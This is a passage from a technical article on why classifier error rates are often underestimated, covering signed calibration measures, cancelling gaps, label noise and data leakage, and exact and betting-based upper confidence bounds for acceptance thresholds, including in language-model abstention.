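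ECE is also an imperfect measure of the gap's size. Overconfident and underconfident cases in the same bin cancel, which lowers it. Gruber and Buettner, in *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond*, prove that ECE and several related measures can be zero for a model whose full set of probabilities is far from correct. Random error raises ECE, because chance differences between scores and outcomes add to the sum in either direction. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier usually has a positive ECE on a finite test set. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, compared estimators on data with known calibration errors. The standard version, with 15 equal-width bins, was too high in 88% of trials with binary classifiers. A high ECE is therefore weak evidence that a classifier understates its risk.

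### Signed measures of calibration

Several groups have restored the sign by dropping the absolute value, but their sign conventions differ. Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, subtract confidence from accuracy, so a positive score means underconfidence. Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2023), in *Two Sides of Miscalibration*, subtract accuracy from confidence, so a positive score means overconfidence. By the algebra above, the first score equals δ and the second equals −δ, regardless of the number of bins.

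These totals have a weakness that ECE partly avoids. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that a signed score near zero may mean either good calibration or that errors in different bins have cancelled, and recommends reporting it beside ECE. Seligmann and colleagues report both measures but found that they usually had nearly the same size, because most of their models were either overconfident on almost all predictions or underconfident on almost all of them.

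When both numbers are available, a reader can separate the two kinds of error. Let O be the part of ECE from bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, and U the part from bins where accuracy exceeds confidence. Then ECE = O + U and δ = U − O, so

O = (ECE − δ)/2 and U = (ECE + δ)/2.

The table applies this to four of the models in the life-expectancy test. The ECE figures come from Michael and colleagues, and the other columns are calculated from their published averages. All values are in percentage points.

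| Model | ECE | δ | Overconfident part (O) | Underconfident part (U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.5 | −18.5 | 18.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 8.5 | −5.3 | 6.9 | 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 4.0 | +1.4 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| GPT-o3 | 2.9 | +0.1 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

Llama 3.1 70B was overconfident throughout, which fits the pattern that Seligmann and colleagues describe. For GPT-o3, almost all the error cancels. It was overconfident in some ranges of confidence, but its overall gap is slightly positive, which is conservative by the definition of Ghandwani and colleagues. Cancellation probably matters more as models improve, because removing general overconfidence leaves errors in both directions.

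Berta and colleagues prove an exact version of this split for two-category classifiers, without bins, and estimate each part separately. Their estimates of the total calibration error and of its overconfident part are designed not to exceed the true values on average. In their benchmark, the typical estimate of the total was 84% of the true value for two-category classifiers. A low estimate is sensible for a researcher who does not want to report miscalibration that isn't there, but it understates overconfidence, the error a safety assessor most needs to know about. Gruber and Buettner instead construct an upper bound on some calibration errors, because they consider lower bounds unsuitable for sensitive applications.

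"Overconfidence" has another meaning in some papers. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) uses it for the average confidence of a classifier on its wrong answers, and uses "underconfidence" for the average doubt (one minus the score) on its right answers. In these terms,

δ = accuracy × underconfidence − error rate × overconfidence.

Every classifier that makes a mistake is overconfident to some degree in this sense, including one whose stated error rate is far too high.

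### When gaps cancel

An overall gap can hide a large understatement of the errors that matter most. For example, a monitoring system might sort 10,000 cases, of which 2% are positive and should raise an alarm. Its developer states a false-negative rate of 5% and a false-positive rate of 3%, but in testing the rates are 20% and 2%.

| | Cases | Errors at the stated rate | Errors observed | Gap in the rate |
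|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed alarms | 200 | 10 | 40 | −15 points |
| False alarms | 9,800 | 294 | 196 | +1 point |
| All errors | 10,000 | 304 | 236 | +0.68 points |

The developer's overall error rate of 3.04% exceeds the observed 2.36%, so the estimate counts as conservative. Yet the system misses four times as many alarms as the developer stated. If π is the proportion of positives, the overall gap is

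δ = π · δ_FN + (1 − π) · δ_FP,

where δ_FN and δ_FP are the gaps for false negatives and false positives. With π = 0.02, the false-positive gap has 49 times the weight of the false-negative gap. Overstating the false-positive rate by one point can therefore offset an understatement of up to 49 points in the false-negative rate.

The sign of the overall gap also depends on the mix of cases. With the same four rates and 10% positives, the stated error rate would be 3.2% and the observed rate 3.8%, a gap of −0.6 points. The gap is negative when positives make up more than one case in sixteen and positive when they make up less, so a developer could make the same estimates look conservative or not by choosing the test population.

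The overall gap is also a misleading measure of harm. Suppose a missed alarm carries a loss of 1 and a false alarm a loss of 0.1. The stated rates imply an expected loss of 0.0039 per case, but the observed rates imply 0.0060, which is about 50% higher. The developer has therefore understated the expected loss despite overstating the overall error rate.

Gaps can also cancel across categories and levels of difficulty. Ao and colleagues tested a Vision Transformer, a type of image classifier, on ImageNet's thousand categories. Its ECE was only 2.2%, but its confidence was too high in 51.7% of the categories, by 7.4 points on average, and too low in the rest, by 4.2 points. Recalibrating the scores with a standard method reduced the ECE to 0.9%, but the classifier was still overconfident in 38.7% of the categories, by 7.2 points on average. In the life-expectancy test, the language models'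 stated chance of success on the hardest questions was 34.2%, while the real chance was 9.6%, and the models tended to be underconfident on easy questions.

### Reporting the sign

The simplest remedy is to report a gap for each type of error, with its formula and the number of cases behind it. For the monitoring system, the gaps are −15 points for missed alarms and +1 point for false alarms. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* recommends a similar breakdown by patient group, with confidence intervals. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) makes a related case for separate figures in screening for diabetic eye disease. Its main safety measure is the proportion of serious cases that the classifier labels as safe, among the cases it does not refer to a doctor. The monitoring system's test set contains only 200 positives, so its gap for missed alarms is less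 certain than its overall gap. Even a rough estimate of that gap is more useful than a precise overall figure, because missed alarms are the error that matters here.

A mean gap, such as Ghandwani and colleagues report, needs another figure beside it because it doesn't show how often the gap is negative. Suppose that two methods both have a mean gap of +0.3 points over 100 random splits of the data and that their gaps are normally distributed. If one method's gaps have a standard deviation of 0.1 points, almost none of them are negative. If the other's have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, 31% are negative. A skewed distribution can have an even larger share of negative gaps. If the gap is −0.1 points on 90 splits and +3.9 points on the other ten, the mean is still +0.3, although the method underestimated the risk on 90% of the splits.

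The share of negative gaps distinguishes these cases. Berta and colleagues publish a comparable figure for estimators of calibration error. Two of their estimators had similar average errors, 28% and 29% relative to the true values, but one overestimated the true value in 75% of trials and the other in 41%.

Judging whether the share of negative gaps is too high takes a statistical test, because the observed rate varies by chance and even an estimate exactly equal to the true error rate would give a negative δ on about half of all test sets. The share also doesn't measure how large the shortfalls are, so an assessor should report the largest one too, and give both figures separately for each type of error. If the monitoring system performed the same way on every split, none of its overall gaps would be negative, but all of its gaps for missed alarms would be.

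## Why do ordinary estimates of the error rate come out too low?

Developers usually estimate an error rate by counting mistakes on labelled data or by averaging their classifier's confidence scores. Both methods often give too low a figure, even when nobody intends to understate the risk. Testing on the training data, choosing the best of several results, and chance can all lower the estimate, but they matter less as the data grow. Overconfident scores, duplicated cases, wrong labels and unrepresentative test cases can lower it as much with a million cases as with a thousand.

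### Testing on the training data

A classifier learns chance patterns in its training data along with the real ones. Suppose every label is a coin toss, so no classifier can do better than R = 50%. The histogram classifier described earlier gives each cell of inputs the most common label among its training cases. In a cell with five training cases, the less common label occurs 1.56 times on average, so the training error is about 31%, although the classifier will get half of all new cases wrong. With 50 cases per cell, the training error is about 44%, and the gap falls from 19 points to 6.

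Nedelko derived the largest possible gap for a given training error t. With M training cases per cell on average, it is approximately

ψ(Mt)/M − t, where ψ(z) ≈ 0.184 + 1.94z for z up to 0.163.

With M = 5 and no training errors, the gap can reach 3.7 percentage points. The earlier example, with 500 training cases and 100 cells, was almost exactly this worst case. With a training error of 2%, the true rate can reach 7.6% on average. Nedelko considers the worst-case distribution of inputs quite typical.

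The classic Vapnik–Chervonenkis bound is much more conservative because it holds for every classification method of the same complexity. For five cases per cell and no training errors, its large-sample form gives an error rate of 12.9%, about three and a half times Nedelko's maximum.

Neural networks can memorise their training data, so counting errors on that data can underestimate the error rate. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026, *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*) trained eight image classifiers on CIFAR-10 test images, and all eight then labelled those images without error. The same designs had error rates of 4.6% to 7.7% on unseen images. Developers can avoid this bias by counting errors only on cases kept out of training. If they have too few cases to set some aside, they can retrain the classifier once for each case, leaving that case out and testing on it. This leave-one-out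 estimate is nearly unbiased.

### Choosing the best result

The error rate on held-out cases tends to be too low when a developer also uses those cases to choose between models. Suppose 20 classifiers all have a true error rate of 10%, and a developer tests them on the same 1,000 cases and reports the best result. Each observed rate has a standard error of 0.95 percentage points. If the classifiers err independently, the lowest of the 20 rates averages about 8.3%, and the lowest of 100 averages about 7.7%. With 10,000 test cases, the lowest of 20 averages 9.4%.

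Real classifiers tend to fail on the same cases, which reduces the bias. If the error counts of any two classifiers have a correlation of 0.75, the bias halves, and the best of 20 has an average measured error rate of about 9.1% on 1,000 cases. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) gives this similarity as one reason why reusing a test set does less harm than theory allows. Choosing the best of many decision thresholds also makes the estimate too low, but usually by less, because neighbouring thresholds give most cases the same label.

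According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), the largest error among k models fixed in advance grows only like √(log k/n) with n test cases. If developers use earlier results to build later models, the guarantee becomes exponentially worse in k.

Several studies have looked for overfitting to reused test sets and found little. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, built by the original procedures. Accuracy fell on the new sets, but the models that did best on the old sets also did best on the new ones, even though newer models had had more opportunity to adapt to the old sets. A similar study of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, found no overfitting. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) also cites an analysis of more than a hundred Kaggle contests that found little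 evidence of severe overfitting.

Fregonara and colleagues measured how much test accuracy rises when settings such as the learning rate are chosen on the test set instead of a separate validation set. They trained 36,000 models on five datasets, trying 30 combinations of settings in each run. The gain was 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 examples in total. On RTE, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the gain was 1.3 to 2.8 points, and the dataset had only 2,767 examples in total.

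Fregonara and colleagues consider the practice fairly harmless when everyone does it, because the ranking of the models barely changed. That is less reassuring for a safety assessor, who needs the error rate itself, since a bias can lower every model's estimated error rate equally without changing the ranking.

The reassuring results also come from particular conditions. Fregonara and colleagues drew settings at random, so earlier results did not influence later trials. Allouah and Duchi deliberately attacked four language-model benchmarks, with up to 32,768 submissions. The leaderboard showed the separate task scores of any entry that no earlier entry had beaten on every task. In the worst tenth of trials, scores on the reused and fresh test data differed by at least 4.6 to 11.9 points, depending on the benchmark. Their study does not establish how often this problem occurs in ordinary development.

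Having many categories also offers some protection, according to *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019). A medical classifier with two categories and a few hundred positive cases has neither that protection nor a large test set, so its developer has more reason to keep a final test set untouched.

### Chance alone

Even an unbiased estimate, which equals R on average, often falls below R. With R = 0.001 and 1,000 test cases, the probability of observing no errors is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. Another 37% of tests produce exactly one error, so the observed rate is correct, and the remaining 26% produce more than one, so it is too high. Underestimates are therefore more common than overestimates.

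With 500 cases the imbalance is greater. About 61% of tests show no errors, and all the others give a rate of at least 0.2%, twice the true one. Reducing the probability of an error-free test to 5% takes about 3,000 cases. A count of zero is weak evidence that a classifier never fails, and Nedelko gives the same warning about a leave-one-out estimate of zero. Unlike a bare count, an upper confidence limit allows for the possibility that a test shows no errors by chance.

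### Overconfident scores

An estimate based on the average confidence score needs no labels, but Ghandwani and colleagues warn that the scores are often too high, so the estimate could seriously understate the risk.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) explained in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* how training can make a network overconfident. A network usually learns by minimising a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label. Even after it labels nearly all training cases correctly, it can reduce this loss by raising those probabilities. Raising one from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts the loss for that case from 0.105 to 0.010. On new cases the network's probabilities remain high, but more of its labels are wrong.

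The calibration error in their tests was typically 4% to 10%. On CIFAR-100, a companion to CIFAR-10 with 100 categories, it was 16.5% for a network with 110 layers and 4.9% for an older one with five. The larger network was more accurate, but its mean confidence was well above its accuracy. Guo and colleagues linked the problem to greater depth and width and to weaker penalties on large weights, but did not claim to have proved the cause.

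That finding no longer describes image classifiers in general. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that most classifiers of the time were only slightly overconfident on familiar data, though more so on data further from the training set. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that several newer networks were underconfident on ImageNet. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right on 86.2% of images and had a calibration error of 9.4%. If its scores were too low throughout, averaging them would give an estimated error rate of about 23%, above the observed 14%.

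A developer can't count on this accidental caution with other data. When Hekler and colleagues retrained such networks on skin-lesion images and degraded the images, calibration error rose along with the error rate, as it had in older networks. They suspect that the better calibration on ImageNet came from extensive earlier training on similar pictures.

Many models that answer questions in words are still strongly overconfident. Byun, Corbeil and colleagues tested eight models on questions about medical images in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026). They drew 20 answers per question and measured confidence by how well the answers agreed. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports tests in which language models stated their confidence as a number. The table shows some of the results converted into error rates.

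| Model | Task | Error rate implied by confidence | Observed error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Medical images | 5.7% | 39.5% |
| InternVL3-8B | Medical images | 18.9% | 38.2% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Medical images | 36.0% | 56.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Question answering | about 2% | about 18% |

Other models err in the opposite direction. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on two of them. The direction of the error therefore has to be measured for each model and task.

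Training by reward may be one reason for the differences. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites work which found that models trained to imitate examples tend to be well calibrated, and that methods which reward preferred answers make models overconfident.

Larger models and datasets don't reliably correct overconfidence. In the tests by Byun and colleagues, the Qwen models with 2, 8 and 32 billion parameters had gaps of 30, 34 and 30 points between confidence and accuracy. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes a result that logistic regression, a very simple classifier, is overconfident even with a large dataset and few parameters. More unlabelled inputs only make the average of the inaccurate confidence scores more precise, so the assessor needs labels to discover the error.

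### Near-duplicates in the training and test data

A classifier can recognise a test image because it has seen almost the same image in training. If a share d of the test cases have such near-duplicates and the classifier gets all of them right, then

observed error rate = (1 − d) × error rate on the other cases.

In standard image collections, near-duplicates of test images in the training set lower the measured error rate only slightly. *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019) reports such duplicates for 3.3% of CIFAR-10's test images and 10% of CIFAR-100's. The researchers who rebuilt the CIFAR-10 test set used a stricter criterion and counted about 8% for CIFAR-10. Most classifiers were right on 99% to 100% of that 8%, so an observed error rate of 7% corresponds to about 7.6% on the other test images.

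Duplicates without correct labels may matter even less. *Reversible Column Networks* (2022) reports about 1,200 copies of ImageNet test images in its network's web-collected training data. Leaving them in raised accuracy by less than 0.1%, which the paper attributes to the missing labels.

Medical and driving data carry a greater risk of overlap between training and test sets, since one patient or journey can supply many similar images. *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets* (2024) found that 1,006 of the 7,470 lesions in DermaMNIST, a collection of skin-lesion images, appear in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. The paper reports a strong suspicion that published accuracies are too high. It advises against measuring the inflation by comparing scores before and after the dataset was corrected, because the correction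 changed both the training and the test images.

Near-duplicate images can leak test data into the training set even after exact copies are removed. *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) describes a test that deliberately moves some test images into the training set. On a clean split, leaking 10% to 20% of the images raised performance sharply. On a split of KITTI, a collection of driving images, each further increase in leaked images raised performance by no more than 2%. This suggested that the data had already leaked, although the split contained no exact duplicates. Recording more frames from the same journeys adds more near-duplicates. The remedy is to keep all the images from one patient or journey on the same side of the split.

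### Wrong labels and unnoticed failures

Errors in the test labels can move the observed rate either way. Let a be the share of cases in which the classifier is right but the recorded label is wrong, and b the share in which the classifier and the recorded label make the same mistake. On a large test set,

observed error rate = R + a − b.

An accurate classifier is right in most cases, so label errors that occur independently of its own mistakes mostly add to a, the share of cases where the classifier is right and the label is wrong. Suppose there are two categories, the true error rate R is 1%, and 3.3% of the labels are wrong at random. Then a is about 3.27%, and b, the share of cases where both are wrong, is about 0.03%. The observed error rate is 4.2%, about four times the true rate.

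The figure of 3.3% is realistic. *BigO(Bench)* (2025) cites an estimate of at least 3.3% wrong labels on average across ten widely used test sets, and 6% in ImageNet's validation set. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) estimates that label error rates in test sets derived from ImageNet are 1.7 to 5.8 times as high as in ImageNet. Missing labels usually raise the observed rate too. *When VLMs Meet Image Classification* (2025) explains that a picture may show several kinds of object but carry only one label, so a classifier that correctly names another object is marked wrong.

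Bad labels rarely account for most of the observed errors. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), a second, independent labeller disagreed with the test labels on 37 items. The classifier disagreed with the test labels on 39.9% of those items and 12.2% of the others, but the disputed items accounted for only 11% of its errors. Developers should check a sample of the labels before blaming them for a high error rate.

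The observed rate falls below R when b exceeds a, which happens when the labels and the classifier tend to be wrong in the same way. In the same study, the test labels came from the same source as the training labels and contained the same kind of error, so a classifier that learned these errors would be marked correct for repeating them.

Unnoticed errors are the most dangerous. Suppose a classifier misses ten cancers in 1,000 patients and doctors also overlook four of them. The records will contain six errors, a rate of 0.6% instead of 1%. The English hospital study of DERM could check fewer than a third of the classifier's labels against a biopsy. If a clinic learns of a missed cancer only when the patient comes back, and a third of such patients do, it will record a third of the missed cancers, however many patients it treats. Only a check that doesn't depend on the classifier's answer,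 such as a biopsy of a random sample of cleared lesions, can reveal the rest.

### Test cases unlike those in use

Test sets often contain too few difficult cases. Suppose a car's pedestrian detector fails on 1% of daytime images and 20% of night-time images, and that 5% of the images it processes in use are taken at night. Then the true error rate, R, is 1.95%. If only 1% of the test images are taken at night, the test's estimate of R will average 1.19%, however many images the test set contains.

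The rebuilt test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet show how large the effect can be even when researchers try to avoid it. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and by 11 to 14 points on the new ImageNet set. A classifier with a 25% error rate on the old ImageNet set would have an error rate of 36% to 39% on the new one. Fregonara and colleagues note that differences in the data explain most of the fall and test-set reuse explains little of it. On CIFAR-10, the fall was far larger than the 0.2 points or less that tuning on the test set produced. Changes after release can widen the gap further.

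Random splitting also makes test cases easier, but less visibly. If a dataset combines several medical studies, a random split puts patients from every study in both the training and test sets. The test then measures performance at hospitals whose patients were in the training data, although the developer may want to sell the classifier to new hospitals. *bioLeak* (2026) compares a random split with one that holds out whole studies. Features deliberately added to leak the answer accounted for 47% of the difference in performance between a careless analysis and a careful one. The choice of features and the method of splitting accounted for the rest.

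Correlated test cases make the estimate less reliable without biasing it. If cases come in groups of size g and the errors within a group have correlation ρ, the variance of the observed rate grows by a factor of 1 + (g − 1)ρ. For 8,000 images from 80 journeys, 100 per journey, and ρ = 0.1, the factor is 10.9, so the images give about as much information as 730 independent ones. At R = 5%, the standard error is 0.8 points instead of 0.24, so the observed rate can easily be a point too low. Reducing the standard error requires images from more journeys, since adding images from the same 80 would barely help.

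Unrepresentative cases can also make a classifier look worse than it is. The biopsied lesions in the DERM study, for example, probably raised the measured false-positive rate. An assessor who knows how the test cases were chosen can often predict the direction of the bias, but needs cases from the conditions of use to measure its size.

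## How does a labelled test set yield an upper bound on the error rate?

An assessor who wants a figure that is rarely too low can report an upper confidence bound instead of the observed error rate. The calculation needs only the number of errors, the number of cases and a confidence level. It accounts only for chance, so duplicated, mislabelled or unrepresentative cases distort the bound as much as they distort the error count.

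### The exact bound

Suppose a classifier makes k errors on n test cases. For any candidate value of R, the binomial distribution gives the probability of k errors or fewer:

P(K ≤ k | R) = Σ C(n, i) · Rⁱ · (1 − R)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0, …, k.

This probability falls as R rises, because a worse classifier is less likely to make so few errors. The one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound, U, is the largest R at which the probability is at least β. *SAFER* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2025) describes it as the largest risk consistent with the observed error rate. For five errors in 1,000 cases and β = 0.05, U is about 1.05%. A classifier with that error rate would make 10.5 errors per test on average, and five or fewer in one test out of twenty.

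The guarantee follows from the definition of U. U falls below R only if the test produces an error count so low that, at the true R, the probability of that count or a lower one is below β. The combined probability of all such counts is therefore below β, whatever R is. Because errors come in whole numbers, the chance of a bound that is too low is usually somewhat less than β. In the earlier example with 99 cases and R = 5%, that chance was 4%.

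If the test shows no errors, the equation has a simple solution. The probability of n correct labels in a row is (1 − R)ⁿ, so

U = 1 − β^(1/n) ≈ ln(1/β)/n.

At 95% confidence, ln(1/β) is almost exactly 3, so the upper bound after n cases without an error is about 3/n. This is known as the "rule of three". The bound is 4.6/n at 99% confidence and 6.9/n at 99.9%.

### How many cases a test needs

To show with 95% confidence that R is at most 0.001, a developer needs 2,995 test cases with no errors, or about 4,740 with one error. The developer should choose the size of the test before running it. The smallest test is often a poor choice, because even a good classifier may fail it. The last column of the table shows the chance that a classifier with R = 0.0005, half the maximum error rate, passes each test.

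| Errors allowed | Cases needed to show R ≤ 0.001 | Chance of passing if R = 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 32% |
| 3 | about 7,750 | 46% |
| 10 | about 16,960 | 77% |

Stricter targets need proportionally more test cases. Pai derives a requirement that an aircraft's sign detector should miss a certain airport sign in fewer than 2 in 10,000 taxi operations. Showing this directly at 95% confidence would take about 15,000 taxi operations without a miss. Pai instead works from the miss rate for single images. The aircraft photographs each sign several times and confirms it after detecting it in enough images, so a modest miss rate per image can give a very low miss rate per operation. But the calculation treats the images as independent, and several pictures of one sign in the same fog are likely to fail together.

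### Simpler formulas

Several other formulas are easier to compute than the exact bound. The table compares them at 95% confidence for tests of 1,000 cases.

| Method | No errors | 5 errors | 100 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain count | 0% | 0.5% | 10.0% |
| Normal approximation | 0% | 0.87% | 11.6% |
| Wilson | 0.27% | 1.02% | 11.7% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.30% | 1.05% | 11.7% |
| Hoeffding | 3.9% | 4.4% | 13.9% |

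The Hoeffding bound adds a fixed margin to the observed rate:

U = k/n + √(ln(1/β)/(2n)).

Hoeffding's bound is valid for any error rate R, and for any loss between 0 and 1, but its margin does not depend on the number of errors observed. The margin must be wide enough for the worst case, R = 50%, where the error count varies most. The count varies much less when errors are rare, so the bound is then very loose. Showing R ≤ 0.001 at 95% confidence would take about 1.5 million test cases with no errors, 500 times as many as the exact bound requires.

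The normal approximation has the opposite weakness, because its bound can be too low. It adds 1.645 standard errors to the observed rate, and estimates the standard error from that same rate. If the test shows no errors, the estimated standard error is zero and so is the bound. In the earlier example with R = 0.001 and 1,000 cases, 37% of tests show no errors, although the formula nominally fails in only 5%. Five errors give a bound of about 0.87%, which is still too low. If R is just above 0.87%, the bound falls below R in about 14% of tests.

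Wilson's formula avoids the collapse to zero by computing the standard error from the candidate value of R. It still approximates the distribution of errors as symmetric, which is inaccurate when errors are rare. After n cases without an error, the Wilson bound at 95% confidence is about 2.7/n, compared with 3/n for the exact bound, and the Wilson bound is too low in up to 6.7% of tests. At 90% confidence it is 1.6/n, compared with 2.3/n, and is too low in up to 19% of tests. At 99% it is higher than the exact bound. Wilson's formula gives a good general-purpose interval, but an assessor who promises a minimum confidence level when errors are rare has little reason to prefer it, since any statistical package can compute the exact bound.

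### Bounds from betting

A newer method treats the test as a series of bets. To check whether R could be as high as some value r, a hypothetical gambler starts with one euro and bets before each case that the classifier will be right, choosing a stake ν between 0 and 1. A correct label multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + νr, and an error multiplies it by 1 − ν(1 − r). If the true rate is r or more, the bets are at best fair, so the money cannot grow on average. Ville's inequality then implies that the probability of the money ever reaching 1/β is at most β. With β = 0.05, turning one euro into more than 20 is strong evidence that R is below r. The upper bound is the smallest r that the bets rule out.

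With a stake of 1 and no errors, the gambler has (1 + r)ⁿ euros after n cases. This passes 20 when r is about 3/n, which is almost the same as the exact bound. But with r = 0.003, a single error would leave the gambler with 0.3% of the money. Practical versions therefore adjust the stake to the variation in errors seen so far.

The betting method has two advantages over Clopper–Pearson. It works for losses of any size between 0 and 1, so an assessor can weight dangerous errors more heavily than minor ones. The theorem also covers the whole series of bets, so the assessor can check the result after every case and stop at any point, whereas the Clopper–Pearson guarantee assumes a test size fixed in advance. For a count of errors in a test of fixed size, the betting bound is slightly looser. In simulated tests of 200 cases with a true error rate of 10%, *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal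 Classification* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) found average 95% bounds of 14.3% for Clopper–Pearson, 15.6% for betting and 18.7% for Hoeffding.

### When the same data choose a threshold

Many systems accept a prediction only if some score suggests that it is safe, and pass the rest to a person. The developer then needs a bound on the error rate among accepted predictions, and usually wants the threshold that accepts the most predictions while keeping this bound below a target. Choosing the threshold this way biases the bound downward, as does reporting the best of several classifiers. Each 95% bound has up to a 5% chance of being below the true error rate, and a search for the most permissive threshold that meets the target tends to select thresholds whose bounds are too low.

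The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction. With K candidate thresholds, the developer computes each bound with β/K in place of β. Dong and Shinnou (2026) give the short proof in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*. Each bound is too low with probability at most β/K, so the probability that any of them is too low is at most β, and the guarantee covers whichever threshold the developer picks. The developer must fix the list of candidates before seeing the labels. The number of error-free accepted cases needed to support a given target grows only logarithmically with K. With 315 candidates and 95% confidence, it rises by a factor of 2.9.

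A developer can avoid the correction by testing the thresholds in an order fixed beforehand, usually starting with the most cautious. Each test uses the full β, and the developer stops at the first threshold that fails. The procedure can select an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most β. This works well if the error rate rises steadily as the system accepts more inputs. However, if an early threshold fails by chance, the developer cannot use any of the later ones.

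### An audit of four rules

In a study published in June 2026, Zhou and Wang compared four ways of choosing such a threshold: the plain count, the Hoeffding bound, the Clopper–Pearson bound and the betting bound. The three bounds used a correction for every candidate threshold and a 90% confidence level. In each simulation, Zhou and Wang used 200 labelled cases to choose a threshold by each method and 5,000 new cases to check the result. They repeated this 100 times for each combination of target and overall error rate.

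With a target of 5%, the threshold chosen by plain count had a true error rate above the target in 49% to 73% of trials. This rule accepts as many predictions as it can while keeping the observed error rate within the target, so the observed rate ends up just under the target and the true rate is about as likely to be above the target as below it. Thresholds chosen with the three bounds never exceeded the target in these simulations, but they differed greatly in how many predictions they accepted.

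| Rule | Accepted, with 10% errors overall and a 10% target | Accepted, with 30% errors overall and a 20% target |
|---|---|---|
| Plain count | 98.2% (target exceeded in 9% of trials) | 83.1% (target exceeded in 59% of trials) |
| Clopper–Pearson | 54.5% | 48.1% |
| Betting | 49.4% | 43.6% |
| Hoeffding | 0% | 0% |

The Hoeffding rule accepted no predictions in eight of the nine combinations. After the correction, it needs 380 accepted cases without an error to support a target of 10%, but only 200 were available. Clopper–Pearson needs 73 for the same target, but it still accepted less than 1% of predictions at the 5% target. The guarantee allowed the bounds to fail in 10% of trials and they failed in none, so they were more conservative than necessary.

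The results on real signals were similar. Zhou and Wang tested detectors of abnormal machine sounds and a detector of AI-generated images, splitting the data at random 50 times. With the plain count, the error rate exceeded its target in 20% to 68% of splits for sounds and 34% to 52% for images. With the three bounds, it did so in at most 2%. The share of predictions that the bounds rejected depended on the detector. For images, the Clopper–Pearson rule accepted 10% of predictions at a target of 20%, and 72% at a target of 40%. The sound detectors were so weak that all three bounds rejected almost everything at targets of 20% or less, which is the correct result for a poor detector but is not apparent from the plain count.

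### What the correction costs: ShiftGuard

*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) gives a worked example using a classifier that was trained on CIFAR-10 and mislabelled 7.1% of test images. Gogulapati looked for rules that would keep the error rate among accepted predictions at or below 5%. Combining five scores, 21 thresholds for each score and three calibration set sizes gave 315 candidate rules, so each bound used β = 0.05/315.

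One of the best scores was entropy, which measures how widely the classifier spreads its confidence over the categories. The chosen rule accepted 846 of 1,000 calibration images. The classifier got 15 of these wrong, an observed error rate of 1.8%, and the corrected upper bound was 4.03%. On 10,000 test images, the rule accepted 84.8% with an observed error rate of 2.05%, less than half the target.

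Much of the bound's looseness came from the correction. Without it, the 95% bound for 15 errors in 846 cases would be about 2.7%. Correcting only for the 21 thresholds of a single score would give about 3.5%, so a developer who chooses one score and one calibration size in advance gets a noticeably tighter bound from the same labels.

Because of this slack, the system accepts fewer predictions than it could while staying under 5%. If it had accepted the 90% of test images with the lowest entropy, its error rate would have been 3.1%. The rule that Gogulapati obtained for a 10% target accepted 94.0% of the test images, with an error rate of 4.45%. The 5% rule rejected 915 more images than the 10% rule, giving up 671 correct answers to prevent 244 errors, which may be a good exchange in a safety-critical use. No one could have justified the 10% rule for a 5% target beforehand, because its observed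 error rate on the calibration images was 5.3%.

More labels tighten the bound, which lets the rule accept more images. The entropy rule accepted 70.8% of the test images with 250 calibration images and 80.6% with 500. These figures come from a single trained network on one dataset, so they illustrate how the correction works but may not predict how much it would lower acceptance elsewhere.

### Answers from language models

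Since 2025, several groups have applied the same bounds to language models that answer questions. A labelled question replaces the test image, and an unacceptable answer counts as an error. *COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) uses the Clopper–Pearson bound to set the highest level of uncertainty at which a system may give its answer. *SAFER* (Wang and colleagues) uses it to decide how many answers to draw for each question so that at least one is acceptable. *SAFER* doesn't need a correction for multiple candidates, because drawing more answers never increases the number of questions without an acceptable one. The bound therefore never rises as the number of draws increases, and choosing the smallest number that passes is equivalent to testing in a fixed order.

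An acceptance threshold has no such property, since the error rate among accepted answers can rise and fall as the threshold moves. Dong and Shinnou prove their guarantee with the Bonferroni correction but drop it in their experiments, on the grounds that they test thresholds in a fixed order. But their printed algorithm checks every threshold and keeps the largest that passes, rather than stopping at the first failure, so the fixed-order argument does not cover it.

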